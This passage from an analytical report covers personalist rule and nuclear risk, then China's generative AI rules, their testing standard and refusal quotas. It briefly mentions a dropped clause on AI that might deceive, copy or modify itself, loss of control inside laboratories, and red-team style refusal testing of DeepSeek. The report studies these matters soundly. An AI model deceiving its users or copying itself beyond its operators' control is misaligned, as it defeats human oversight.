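Tselios and Tompkins got a different result in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*. They used records from 224 countries between 1960 and 2016 to study whether a country had at least one natural disaster, or one technological disaster such as an explosion or chemical spill, in a given year. Higher income clearly went with fewer natural disasters. This link was weaker for technological disasters, where population density mattered more. Political factors mattered little, though there was weak evidence that countries whose citizens had more voice and a freer press had more natural disasters.

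Under-reporting could produce that odd finding. An event entered the database if, for example, ten people were reported killed, and a free press reports more deaths. The method also compares each country only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of geography, but it makes the study especially vulnerable to the illusion of reform, in which a country that becomes more open seems more dangerous because more of its deaths are reported. The method also provides no information about countries whose politics barely changed during the period.

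The clearest difference in technological safety between democracies and non-democracies appears under economic pressure. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) argues that economic sanctions push companies to cut spending on safety, and that elected governments have more reason to prevent this because voters can remove them from office. It found that sanctions increased the damage from industrial accidents only in non-democracies. If democracies report accidents more honestly, that would make them look worse, so it cannot explain this result. But the finding covers only countries under economic pressure, so it does not establish that democracies have safer factories in normal times.

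Policy and corruption can affect safety under either kind of government. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (Blanton and Peksen, 2018) found that business-friendly regulation and other pro-market policies were associated with more major industrial disasters across 127 countries between 1981 and 2011. *Corruption Kills* (Cevik and Jalles, 2023) found that corruption increased deaths from natural disasters in 135 countries. Democracies can have weak regulators and corrupt officials, and India had been a democracy for decades when gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

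Floods kill fewer people in countries with accountable governments, even after controlling for income, but the difference is modest. There is no comparable evidence that democracies are generally better at preventing technological disasters. None of these studies can measure the risk of a nuclear launch or an escaped germ weapon, because such events are too rare for statistical analysis.

The best case for a large democratic advantage comes from famine. China's famine of 1959–1961 killed tens of millions of people. India was also very poor but had no famine on that scale after independence, so income cannot easily explain the difference. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press reports hunger early and that voters punish governments that ignore it. But a famine develops over months, which gives newspapers time to alarm a government into acting. Faults such as Chernobyl's control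 rods or Fukushima's low sea wall can also go uncorrected for years, but they produce no visible victims until there is an accident.

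## Do personalist rulers accept fewer constraints than ruling parties?

Mao dominated the Communist Party during China's great famine. The same party has governed ever since, and China has not had another famine on that scale. This suggests that rule by one man may be more dangerous than rule by a party, but the evidence is weak because China also became much richer. Testing the idea requires a way to measure how much power a leader has over his colleagues.

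### Measuring personal rule

The index that Geddes, Wright and Frantz published in 2018 asks eight questions about each dictatorship in each year. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, sort them into two groups. Four are about the government and the ruling party:

- Does high office depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
- Did he create a new party after taking power?
- Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee?
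- Is that committee absent, or a rubber stamp?

The others are about the security forces:

- Does he personally control them?
- Does he promote loyal officers or force others to retire?
- Has he created a guard or militia loyal to himself?
- Does he imprison or kill officers without a fair trial?

A statistical model combines the answers, each an imperfect sign of the leader's personal power, into a score between 0 and 1. None of the questions is about safety, so a link between the score and a country's safety record would not be true by definition.

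Other researchers measure personal rule differently, and their results often disagree. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six measures across the world's autocracies. Correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly all six count Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, but they disagree about Mao's China.

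Geddes's original categories describe whole regimes, so they put Stalin and Mao under single-party rule. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) uses her data to build an index of the leader's own power, which classifies Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin. The index is more useful here because it allows comparisons between leaders of the same party.

### Slower growth

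Blattman and colleagues wanted to know whether personal rule harms the economy. Between 1961 and 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 percent in democracies and 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies, where a party, army or legislature limits the leader. In personalist autocracies it was 1.37 percent. To allow for other differences between countries, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

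log income = *a* × autocracy + *b* × personalist + recent income + country and year effects

"Autocracy" is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and "personalist" is 1 only for a personalist autocracy. So *a* is the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and *b* is the extra effect of personal rule. The equation includes recent income because countries often change regime during a slump.

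In all seven versions, *a* was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In three versions *b* was clearly negative, with personal rule reducing national income by about 1 percent in its first year. In the other four it was not statistically significant, and in three of those it was slightly positive. These results support only the conditional conclusion that if autocracy slows growth, personalist regimes account for the slowdown.

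The connection with safety is indirect. By one of the measures, personalist regimes also had higher child mortality and lower school enrolment than other autocracies, and a government that runs clinics badly may well inspect factories badly too. But Blattman and colleagues give the Soviet Union after Stalin as an example of an institutionalised autocracy. That government built Biopreparat and the Chernobyl reactors, so the institutions that help an economy grow evidently don't guarantee care with dangerous technology.

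### Who seeks nuclear weapons

According to Way and Weeks, nuclear weapons can protect a personalist ruler from the foreign intervention he fears without requiring an army strong enough to overthrow him. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler until 2003, was so afraid of a coup that he limited communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who are much less likely to stage a coup. A personalist ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the cost.

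Way and Weeks used data from 1946 to 2009 and two lists of nuclear weapons programmes. Based on the first list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.7 percent for all other regimes. Based on the second, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent. Non-personalist autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies.

Some of this gap could arise because personalist rulers take longer to build a bomb. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and never succeeded. Way and Weeks therefore did a second analysis that looked only at when programmes began. In a given year, a personalist regime without a programme was about 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to start one as other regimes without one. But the lists contain only 15 and 17 starts, so a few different decisions could change the result considerably.

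Foreign threats might explain both personalist rule and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks used a country's number of land borders as a rough measure of danger. They didn't use its actual conflicts because personalist rulers start more of them, so controlling for conflict would hide part of those rulers' effect. Land borders are a poor measure of how much Libya had to fear from the United States. However, when they used long-running rivalries instead, the link between personalist rule and seeking nuclear weapons became slightly stronger. A leader's past may also matter, since former rebels seem especially likely to seek nuclear weapons once in office. Stalin and Mao had both been revolutionaries.

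The best statistical evidence that personalist rulers accept fewer constraints concerns which rulers seek nuclear weapons, because a ruler who seeks them despite sanctions and treaties is rejecting a constraint on himself. This evidence does not show that personalist rulers are careless with the weapons once they have them.

### Why the programmes went wrong

Personalist rulers are also bad at building the weapons they want. McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, calls this the "personalist paradox", an idea from the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan. The lack of constraints makes it easy for such a ruler to start a nuclear programme, but his weak bureaucracy makes it hard to finish one.

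The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that tried to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in an average of seven years. Of the ten attempts since 1970, only three succeeded, and those took an average of 17 years. Hymans blames bad management, especially in states that run on personal favours, where rulers interfere with their scientists. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a discussion of his book, McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) praise his history but disagree about the explanation. One reviewer wants more attention to other causes, and another doubts that meddling leaders were to blame. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and later controls on nuclear exports also made the work harder.

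Mao's case counts against the idea that personal rule itself ruins nuclear projects. He was as dominant as any leader in the data, but he let Nie Rongzhen manage China's nuclear programme with little interference, according to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013). Way and Weeks similarly point out that Stalin dominated a highly developed bureaucracy.

The historical evidence from Iraq and Libya reveals more about what such rulers know. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) uses archives and fieldwork to describe nuclear programmes that neither ruler understood. In 1985 Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil,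 and Saddam put Kamil in charge of them.

Muammar Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s. Afterwards, scientists often did not turn up for work, and sand clogged the cooling pipes of a research reactor because staff could not filter the water. A ruler who can't find out about a problem as basic as dirty cooling water probably can't find out whether his reactor is safe.

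Fear of the ruler was only one cause of these failures. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately delayed the work, but never did so, and Gaddafi could hardly dismiss scientists when Libya had so few. VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, reports that Braut-Hegghammer said in a talk there that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority. A poor, badly educated country would also have struggled under a committee. Fortunately, the incompetence kept nuclear weapons away from both rulers.

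### Who gets the ability to fire

A ruler who obtains such weapons has to decide when his officers will be able to use them. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between positive and negative control the always/never dilemma. He distinguished assertive control, in which political leaders keep the ability to fire to themselves, from delegative control, in which officers have it. Arceneaux (2023) points out in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that soldiers must eventually be able to fire, so he classifies countries by when their soldiers gain that ability.

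| Type of control | When officers can fire | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Preparations alarm the enemy, and leaders lose oversight |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | An enemy strikes before the weapons are ready |

In Feaver's theory, leaders who distrust their officers tend to choose assertive control, while those who fear a sudden attack tend to delegate. Arceneaux names foreign military threats, domestic instability and relations with the armed forces as the main influences on the choice. A personalist ruler often fears both his generals and his foreign enemies, so his choice can't be predicted from his type of rule alone. Conditional control suits a ruler with both fears, because he can keep the weapons locked up until the foreign danger exceeds the danger of a coup.

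Delegation isn't peculiar to dictators either, as Britain's missile submarines show.

### Saddam's orders in January 1991

In January 1991, when an American-led coalition was about to drive its army out of Kuwait, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but no nuclear ones. Its forces had moved 25 missile warheads filled with germs or toxins, and more than 150 bombs, to sites from which they could use them. In 1995 Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that Saddam had authorised commanders in advance to fire chemical and biological missiles if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad.

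This was a large concession from a man who barely let his generals talk to one another. He apparently decided that an attack that killed him or cut him off was a greater danger than a disloyal missile commander, as Feaver's theory predicts for a ruler facing a much stronger enemy. His decision also fits conditional control, since he released the weapons only when war was close.

No commander used the weapons. The nuclear attack that would have triggered the orders never came, and the missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia carried conventional explosives. There is reason to doubt the evidence, because the officials who described the orders had denied for years that Iraq had any biological weapons, and they had reason to present the weapons as purely retaliatory. The inspectors noted that the orders did not rule out using the weapons first.

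### North Korea's nuclear law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons". Under the law, a nuclear strike will follow automatically and immediately if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify how the strike would be launched, which could be by a computer or by officers with orders to fire if they lost contact with Kim.

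Kim may have rejected a fully automatic system, as Soviet leaders did. He may have published the threat of automatic retaliation anyway, because it can discourage an attempt to kill him even if it is false. South Korea has openly planned for strikes on the North's leadership, so he has reason to want his enemies to believe it.

The law also requires officials to store the weapons safely and protect them from theft. It constrains Kim's subordinates but not Kim. Arceneaux says the party's military committee keeps the warheads in peacetime, but he has found no evidence of coded locks on them. He expects Kim to hand the warheads to missile units early in a crisis, when they would be most vulnerable to an American attack.

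Arceneaux classifies Russia as conditional too, and China as assertive. Kim and Putin are strongmen, but North Korea and Russia also face conventional forces much stronger than their own, which would give any government a reason to prepare its weapons quickly. These cases therefore don't establish that strongmen delegate earlier than ruling parties. The Russian classification is also debatable, because it depends partly on the claim that Russia keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles. In Podvig's history, the missiles in silos have carried their warheads since the 1960s.

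### Stalin and Brezhnev

Comparing leaders of the same country avoids some of these problems. Under Stalin, safety at Soviet nuclear plants was very poor. From 1949 to 1956 the Mayak plant released about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951, while Lavrenti Beria, who had run the secret police, was in charge of the bomb project. A plant manager who stopped production to protect the villagers would have risked his life.

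By Brezhnev's time the Soviet Union had locks on its strategic missiles and had apparently divided the authority to launch them. But it also knew more about radiation, had more money, and was no longer racing to end an American nuclear monopoly, and any of these changes could explain the improvement as well as collective leadership does. The improvement was also uneven, as the navy kept dumping radioactive waste and old reactors in Arctic seas.

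Stalin unintentionally held back the Soviet biological weapons programme by supporting Lysenko's campaign against genetics. Officials planned a similar campaign against modern physics in 1949 but cancelled it, reportedly because it would have harmed the bomb project. By contrast, Biopreparat, the later biological weapons organisation, grew under Brezhnev's collective leadership without a dictator forcing it through. His government gave biologists more freedom and money, which some of them used to design better weapons.

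Stalin's successors accepted limits that he had refused. In 1946 he rejected an American plan for international control and inspection of atomic energy, though any Soviet government might have done so while only the United States had the bomb. Khrushchev signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in 1972 Brezhnev agreed to limits on missile launchers and missile defences. Brezhnev also joined the Biological Weapons Convention that year, then violated it. American satellites could count missile silos but could not see biological weapons work inside a laboratory. The difference in how the Soviet Union treated the missile and biological weapons agreements probably had more to do with the risk of detection than with how many people shared power.

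### China under Mao, his successors and Xi

Deng Xiaoping tried to prevent any later leader from ruling as Mao had. *China in Xi's "New Era"* lists his main methods: fixed terms of office, a retirement age, regular party meetings and the transfer of some authority from the party to government agencies. The leaders who followed Mao also accepted more international constraints. Mao's government had denounced the 1963 partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never ratified that treaty.

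Those leaders, however, wanted foreign trade and technology, and by the 1990s they had a tested arsenal, so they gave up less by joining the treaties than Mao would have. They continued atmospheric nuclear tests until 1980, four years after his death. Like Mao, they stored warheads separately from missiles. If the US State Department is right, China was still developing biological weapons after it joined the convention against them.

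Xi has reversed much of what Deng did. V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, rates how far governments portray their leaders as having extraordinary abilities. *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja, 2022) reports that China's score was very high under Mao, fell a long way afterwards and was almost as high again by 2017. Xi has since removed most members of the Central Military Commission, and *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) notes that he has put a close ally in charge of the body that oversees AI.

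China began building its new missile fields around 2020, after Xi had consolidated his power. The timing fits the idea that personal rule weakens restraint, but the American weapons and defences that Zhang blames for the expansion would have worried any Chinese leader. Some of the supposed change also predates Xi's consolidation. Michael Chase, a reviewer in McAllister and colleagues' discussion, described China as reluctant to join formal arms control agreements in early 2013, a few months after Xi took over, and attributed this partly to the much larger American and Russian arsenals.

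### What colleagues can prevent

The best argument for party rule is that a leader behaves more carefully if his colleagues can remove him. In an interview with the University of Wisconsin magazine On Wisconsin, the political scientist Jessica Weeks calls such regimes "machines". Their leaders avoid wars they may lose because other senior figures would punish them for losing.

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. They had prepared a report accusing him of taking the world to the brink of nuclear war by putting missiles in Cuba. He had many other failures, so Cuba may not have been the deciding reason, but they could hold it against him and survive. In China in 1959, by contrast, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies that were causing the famine. Mao dismissed him and continued the policies, and the famine got worse.

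A ruling party also makes a leader's departure less dangerous. Good Authority reports that the more personalised a regime is, the less likely it is to outlast its leader. If a nuclear-armed regime collapsed, it would be unclear who controlled its warheads.

But colleagues can restrain a ruler only if they know about a danger and want to prevent it, and Biopreparat's secrecy kept most of them from knowing. They also had less personal reason to prevent an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, which mainly endangered people there, than Khrushchev's colleagues had to prevent a nuclear war, which would have killed them too.

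The best counterargument is that a ruler whom no one can block can accept a drastic constraint quickly. In December 2003 Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within months American and British specialists were removing the equipment. No party committee or general could stop him. Gorbachev, who had to contend with both, never ended the Soviet biological programme. Libya gave up much less than the Soviet Union would have by ending that programme, since the Libyan nuclear programme had barely worked. But Gaddafi let foreigners into his weapons sites, while Russia never let them into its military laboratories.

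A ruler who can make such a decision alone can also reverse it. The Lowy Institute's *The move to one-man rule in China and beyond* (2017) warns that unconstrained leaders can change their policies on a whim. Gaddafi had not reversed his decision when rebels, helped by NATO air strikes, overthrew and killed him in 2011. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

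## What do China's generative AI rules require?

On 10 July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures, the country's first binding rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, led the group. The others included the ministries of public security, science and education. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still the basis for deciding which chatbots the Chinese public can use.

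Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve virtues that includes patriotism and harmony. It bans content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", and also covers terrorism, obscenity, discrimination, copyright and privacy. These quotations come from the English text in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws.

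### What the government relaxed

The government had published a stricter draft in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
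| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is accurate and objective | Companies must take effective measures to improve it |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
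| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own, but other laws still apply |

No company could have met the draft rules' standard of accuracy, because language models sometimes produce false statements. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng say the final rules judge companies by their conduct, whereas the draft judged them by results. They think comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime influenced this change. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) connected the looser rules with China's need to compete for leadership in AI.

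The final rules kept most of the political duties. The government dropped a ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", but kept the bans on subversion and separatism. It therefore gave its AI industry considerable leeway on accuracy, deadlines and fines, but very little on politics. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, similarly read the final text as an attempt to get the benefits of chatbots while protecting political security.

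Some changes also matter less than they seem to. For example, the final rules don't mention checking users' real names, but an earlier regulation on synthetic media already required it, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The final rules also require companies to explain to government inspectors where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and to supply data and technical help. Sun and Zeng think this is stricter than the draft, which asked only for descriptions.

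### Which services have to file

Companies must assess a service and file it with the government if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but it clearly covers a chatbot that millions of people might ask about the news. An app that just passes its users' questions to a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with a local office.

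The rules do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, a bank can give its staff a chatbot without filing it, and a laboratory can train a model of any power and use it internally.

This exemption makes sense if the main worry is what the public reads, since a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use doesn't spread propaganda or rumours. It makes much less sense for catastrophic risks. Loss of control could begin inside a laboratory, and thieves could steal a dangerous model before its developer released it.

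### How the test works

The Interim Measures do not explain how to assess a chatbot. In February 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards issued a technical document that does, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). A national standard based on it took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, gives the full text. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing system, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

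Companies helped to write both documents. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business as drafters, alongside universities, state institutes and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, joined them for the 2025 standard.

Under that standard, a company would do roughly the following:

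1. Sample each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", leave that source out.
2. Build a list of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting prohibited content, and update it every week.
3. Filter all the training data and check what remains. Reviewers examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.
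4. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and update them every month.
5. Put at least 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random, to the model. At least 90 percent of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company does this once with human judges and once with software.
6. Write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. Try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second.

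The limit on refusals stops companies from building a chatbot that refuses all questions about China, which would be easier than building one that gives permitted answers. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model therefore has to discuss the party's history without saying anything the party prohibits.

Companies mostly test themselves. Under the 2024 document, they could do the assessment in-house or hire someone else. An in-house report needed signatures from the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal side. A company that failed a requirement could say so in the report, explain why and describe how it planned to fix the problem. The document doesn't set a limit on failures, so the regulator decides how many are too many.

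The 2025 standard is looser than the 2024 document in places. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the standard lets each company set the threshold. The standard also drops the explicit ban on training with information that China's internet controls block.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a start-up has built a Chinese-language text chatbot and would like to use an online forum as training data. It samples 1,000 pages and finds prohibited content on 62 of them, or 6.2 percent, so it may not use the forum.

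It ends up with 50 million documents from other sources, which pass both checks after filtering. Its reviewers read 4,000 of them and object to 120, so 97 percent are clean. Its software scans 5 million and flags 80,000, so 98.4 percent are clean.

The company then asks the model 1,000 test questions. Human judges reject 70 of the answers, and in a separate run the software rejects 88. The pass rates, 93 and 91.2 percent, both meet the requirement.

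Refusals give it more trouble:

| Attempt | Refusals among 300 questions it should refuse (minimum 285) | Refusals among 300 questions it should answer (maximum 15) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 279 | 9 | Fails: too willing to answer |
| After retraining | 294 | 24 | Fails: too cautious |
| After more retraining | 288 | 12 | Passes |

The start-up has passed and can now file its report, even though its model gave a prohibited answer to 7 percent of the test questions. The rate in public use will probably be lower, since most people ask about things like homework and recipes, but a stubborn user could get the model to say something banned fairly quickly.

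### Which hazards the test covers

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of keywords and test questions for each risk, so multiplying these minimums by the number of risks in each group shows which groups are emphasized most.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
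| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 |
| Commercial harm, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Harm to individuals, such as invasion of privacy | 7 | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 0 | 40 |

These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords and 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. Each company decides how to distribute the rest.

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism. Others, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, worry democratic governments too. According to a note in CSET's translation of the draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft mainly targets content the Communist Party finds objectionable. But the note's examples include bullying, defamation and pornography as well as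 criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

None of the 31 risks mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The standard doesn't require a question about making nerve gas, though a conscientious company could include one, since the answer might promote terrorism or endanger someone's health.

Such questions would hardly affect the result anyway, because the test combines all the risks into one pass rate. Suppose a company added 20 questions about biological weapons to a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. If the model answered all ten with usable instructions, its pass rate would fall by one percentage point, and it could give 90 other prohibited answers and still pass. A 90 percent threshold is tolerable for rude or defamatory answers but far too low for answers that could lead to thousands of deaths.

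In principle, the same weakness applies to politics, because a model could fail every question about subversion and lose only a few points. But the government doesn't seem to rely on the averages. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were themselves testing companies' models, with many questions on politically sensitive subjects.

### The clause on long-term risks

A sentence about catastrophic risks in the February 2024 document told companies to pay close attention to the "long-term risks" of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the danger of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

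No test enforced the clause, which was among the general provisions in chapter four. Companies had to assess themselves only against chapters five to eight, so they could meet every assessed requirement without considering weapons.

The clause also didn't last. The October 2023 draft, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), did not include it among the general provisions. It appeared in February 2024 but was gone from the draft national standard that May. The final standard, which companies have to test against, does not address the dangers the clause covered. The committee may have decided that a standard should contain only things a company can test, and it later took up these dangers in a separate governance framework.

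### Filings and enforcement

By early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services on file at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services were on file, and another 955 apps that use a filed model were registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

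The totals show that the system can process many applications and doesn't stop companies from launching products. It is unclear how strict the system is, because the notice omits how many applications officials rejected or sent back for changes. Apple also completed a filing in November 2026 that extended its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to the related news in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

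The government acts against companies and users that break the rules. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. In February 2026 it cracked down on false information spread without an AI label, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These campaigns target what the public sees. It is much harder to tell whether anyone checks a company's claim that 96 percent of its training data is clean. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

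### What Chinese chatbots will not say

In January 2025 the American company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, and the model refused to answer about 85 percent of them. Ordinary users would see a much lower refusal rate, since Promptfoo deliberately chose sensitive subjects. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu made a fairer comparison by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

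These results fit with the rules working as intended, but they don't prove that the rules are the cause. Chinese internet companies were censoring their services long before 2023, and a model trained on a censored internet will pick up some of its gaps. Researchers also can't compare Chinese chatbots before and after the rules, because hardly any were open to the public before then.

There is better evidence that some of the censorship is deliberate. People using DeepSeek's own app have watched it start to answer a sensitive question and then delete the text, which suggests a filter separate from the model. Companies also have a direct reason to install one, since under the written standard they are supposed to detect prohibited input with keyword matching and other software.

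The test also limits how often a model can refuse questions it should answer. A model that refused 85 percent of all questions about China's political system would fail if enough of them were in that group. Over time the rules may therefore produce fewer refusals and more answers that repeat the official view, which are harder for a user to recognise as censorship.

### Labels and companion chatbots

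The Interim Measures already required companies to label AI-generated images and video. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it, or when they suspect that a post came from AI.

Labels help people spot fraud and faked videos. They also help the authorities trace who made a rumour, because the hidden label identifies the service that produced the content.

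Chatbots that act as friends or lovers got their own rules on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' summary includes much that has little to do with politics:

- Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors.
- If a user shows signs of dependence, the chatbot must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user seems to be in danger of suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
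- Companies may not flatter users excessively or manipulate their emotions to make them dependent.

Such a service needs a safety assessment before it launches, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules again include fines, of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health. These sums are small for a large company, but the authorities can also close the service.

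As in 2023, the final text was narrower than the draft. The December 2025 draft covered any service that imitates a person and interacts with users emotionally. The final rules apply only if the emotional interaction is ongoing, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and education. The draft also referred to preventing "abuse and loss of control". Because the rule was about companion chatbots, this probably meant poorly controlled services, not AI systems escaping their operators.

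The political bans still apply to companion chatbots, which may not incite subversion or promote "historical nihilism", the party's term for criticism of its official history.

China is adding other rules. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes draft rules on digital humans and a trial regulation from ten government departments on reviewing the ethics of AI projects. These reviews could cover some research that the Interim Measures do not.

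### Censorship or a start on safety?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the name of the standard doesn't show which the government meant. The rules can be read as censorship presented as safety. The best evidence for this reading is the filing test, which requires a company to file if its service could sway or mobilise the public, however harmless its model is otherwise. A company need not file a model that could help to design a pathogen, as long as the public can't use it. A government worried mainly about catastrophe would have based the test on capability. The relaxations of 2023 and the removal of the clause on long-term risks also support this reading.

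Zou and Zhang, legal and media scholars, describe the Measures more mildly, as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. Their description is closer to the text than "censorship" alone. Rules against discrimination, leaks of personal data and chatbots that encourage suicide protect ordinary people, and the party gains little from them beyond keeping the public content.

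The other reading is that China is building the ability to regulate AI and can later apply it to different risks. There is some evidence for this. The government now has a register of more than 1,200 services, and it has the legal right to examine their training data and the power to suspend them. Companies are used to testing their models and reporting the results. The companion rules show that officials can extend this system within a few years to a new hazard that doesn't threaten the party.

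The register, the inspections and the power to suspend a service would be useful against almost any risk, but the test would not. A reviewer with a list of rules can judge whether an answer insults a national hero, but it takes a biologist to judge whether one would help someone make a pathogen, and weeks of work to find out what a determined expert could get a model to do. A regulator would also have to end the exemption for internal use, which would mean supervising the laboratories of China's most valuable AI companies, and possibly those of its armed forces.

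All of these rules limit companies and users, and none restricts what the party's leaders may do with AI. On present evidence, the first reading better describes the purpose of the 2023 rules, and the second describes a way the government could use them but so far mostly hasn't.

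## Do China and Russia restrict dangerous AI capabilities?

In May 2024, China removed a clause on weapons and self-copying AI from its chatbot standard. That September, it included the same dangers in a separate, voluntary document. Since then, Chinese leaders and regulators have described catastrophic AI risks in increasing detail but have rarely required developers to address them.

| Measure | Date | Does it bind developers? | Who checks? |
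|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | No | No one assigned |
| Company safety commitments | December 2024, expanded July 2025 | No | The companies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No | Its members |
| Politburo study session on AI | April 2025 | No | No one assigned |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | It gives them no duties | No one assigned |
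| Controls on AI exports | October 2026 | Registration yes, the rest is a draft | Commerce ministry |

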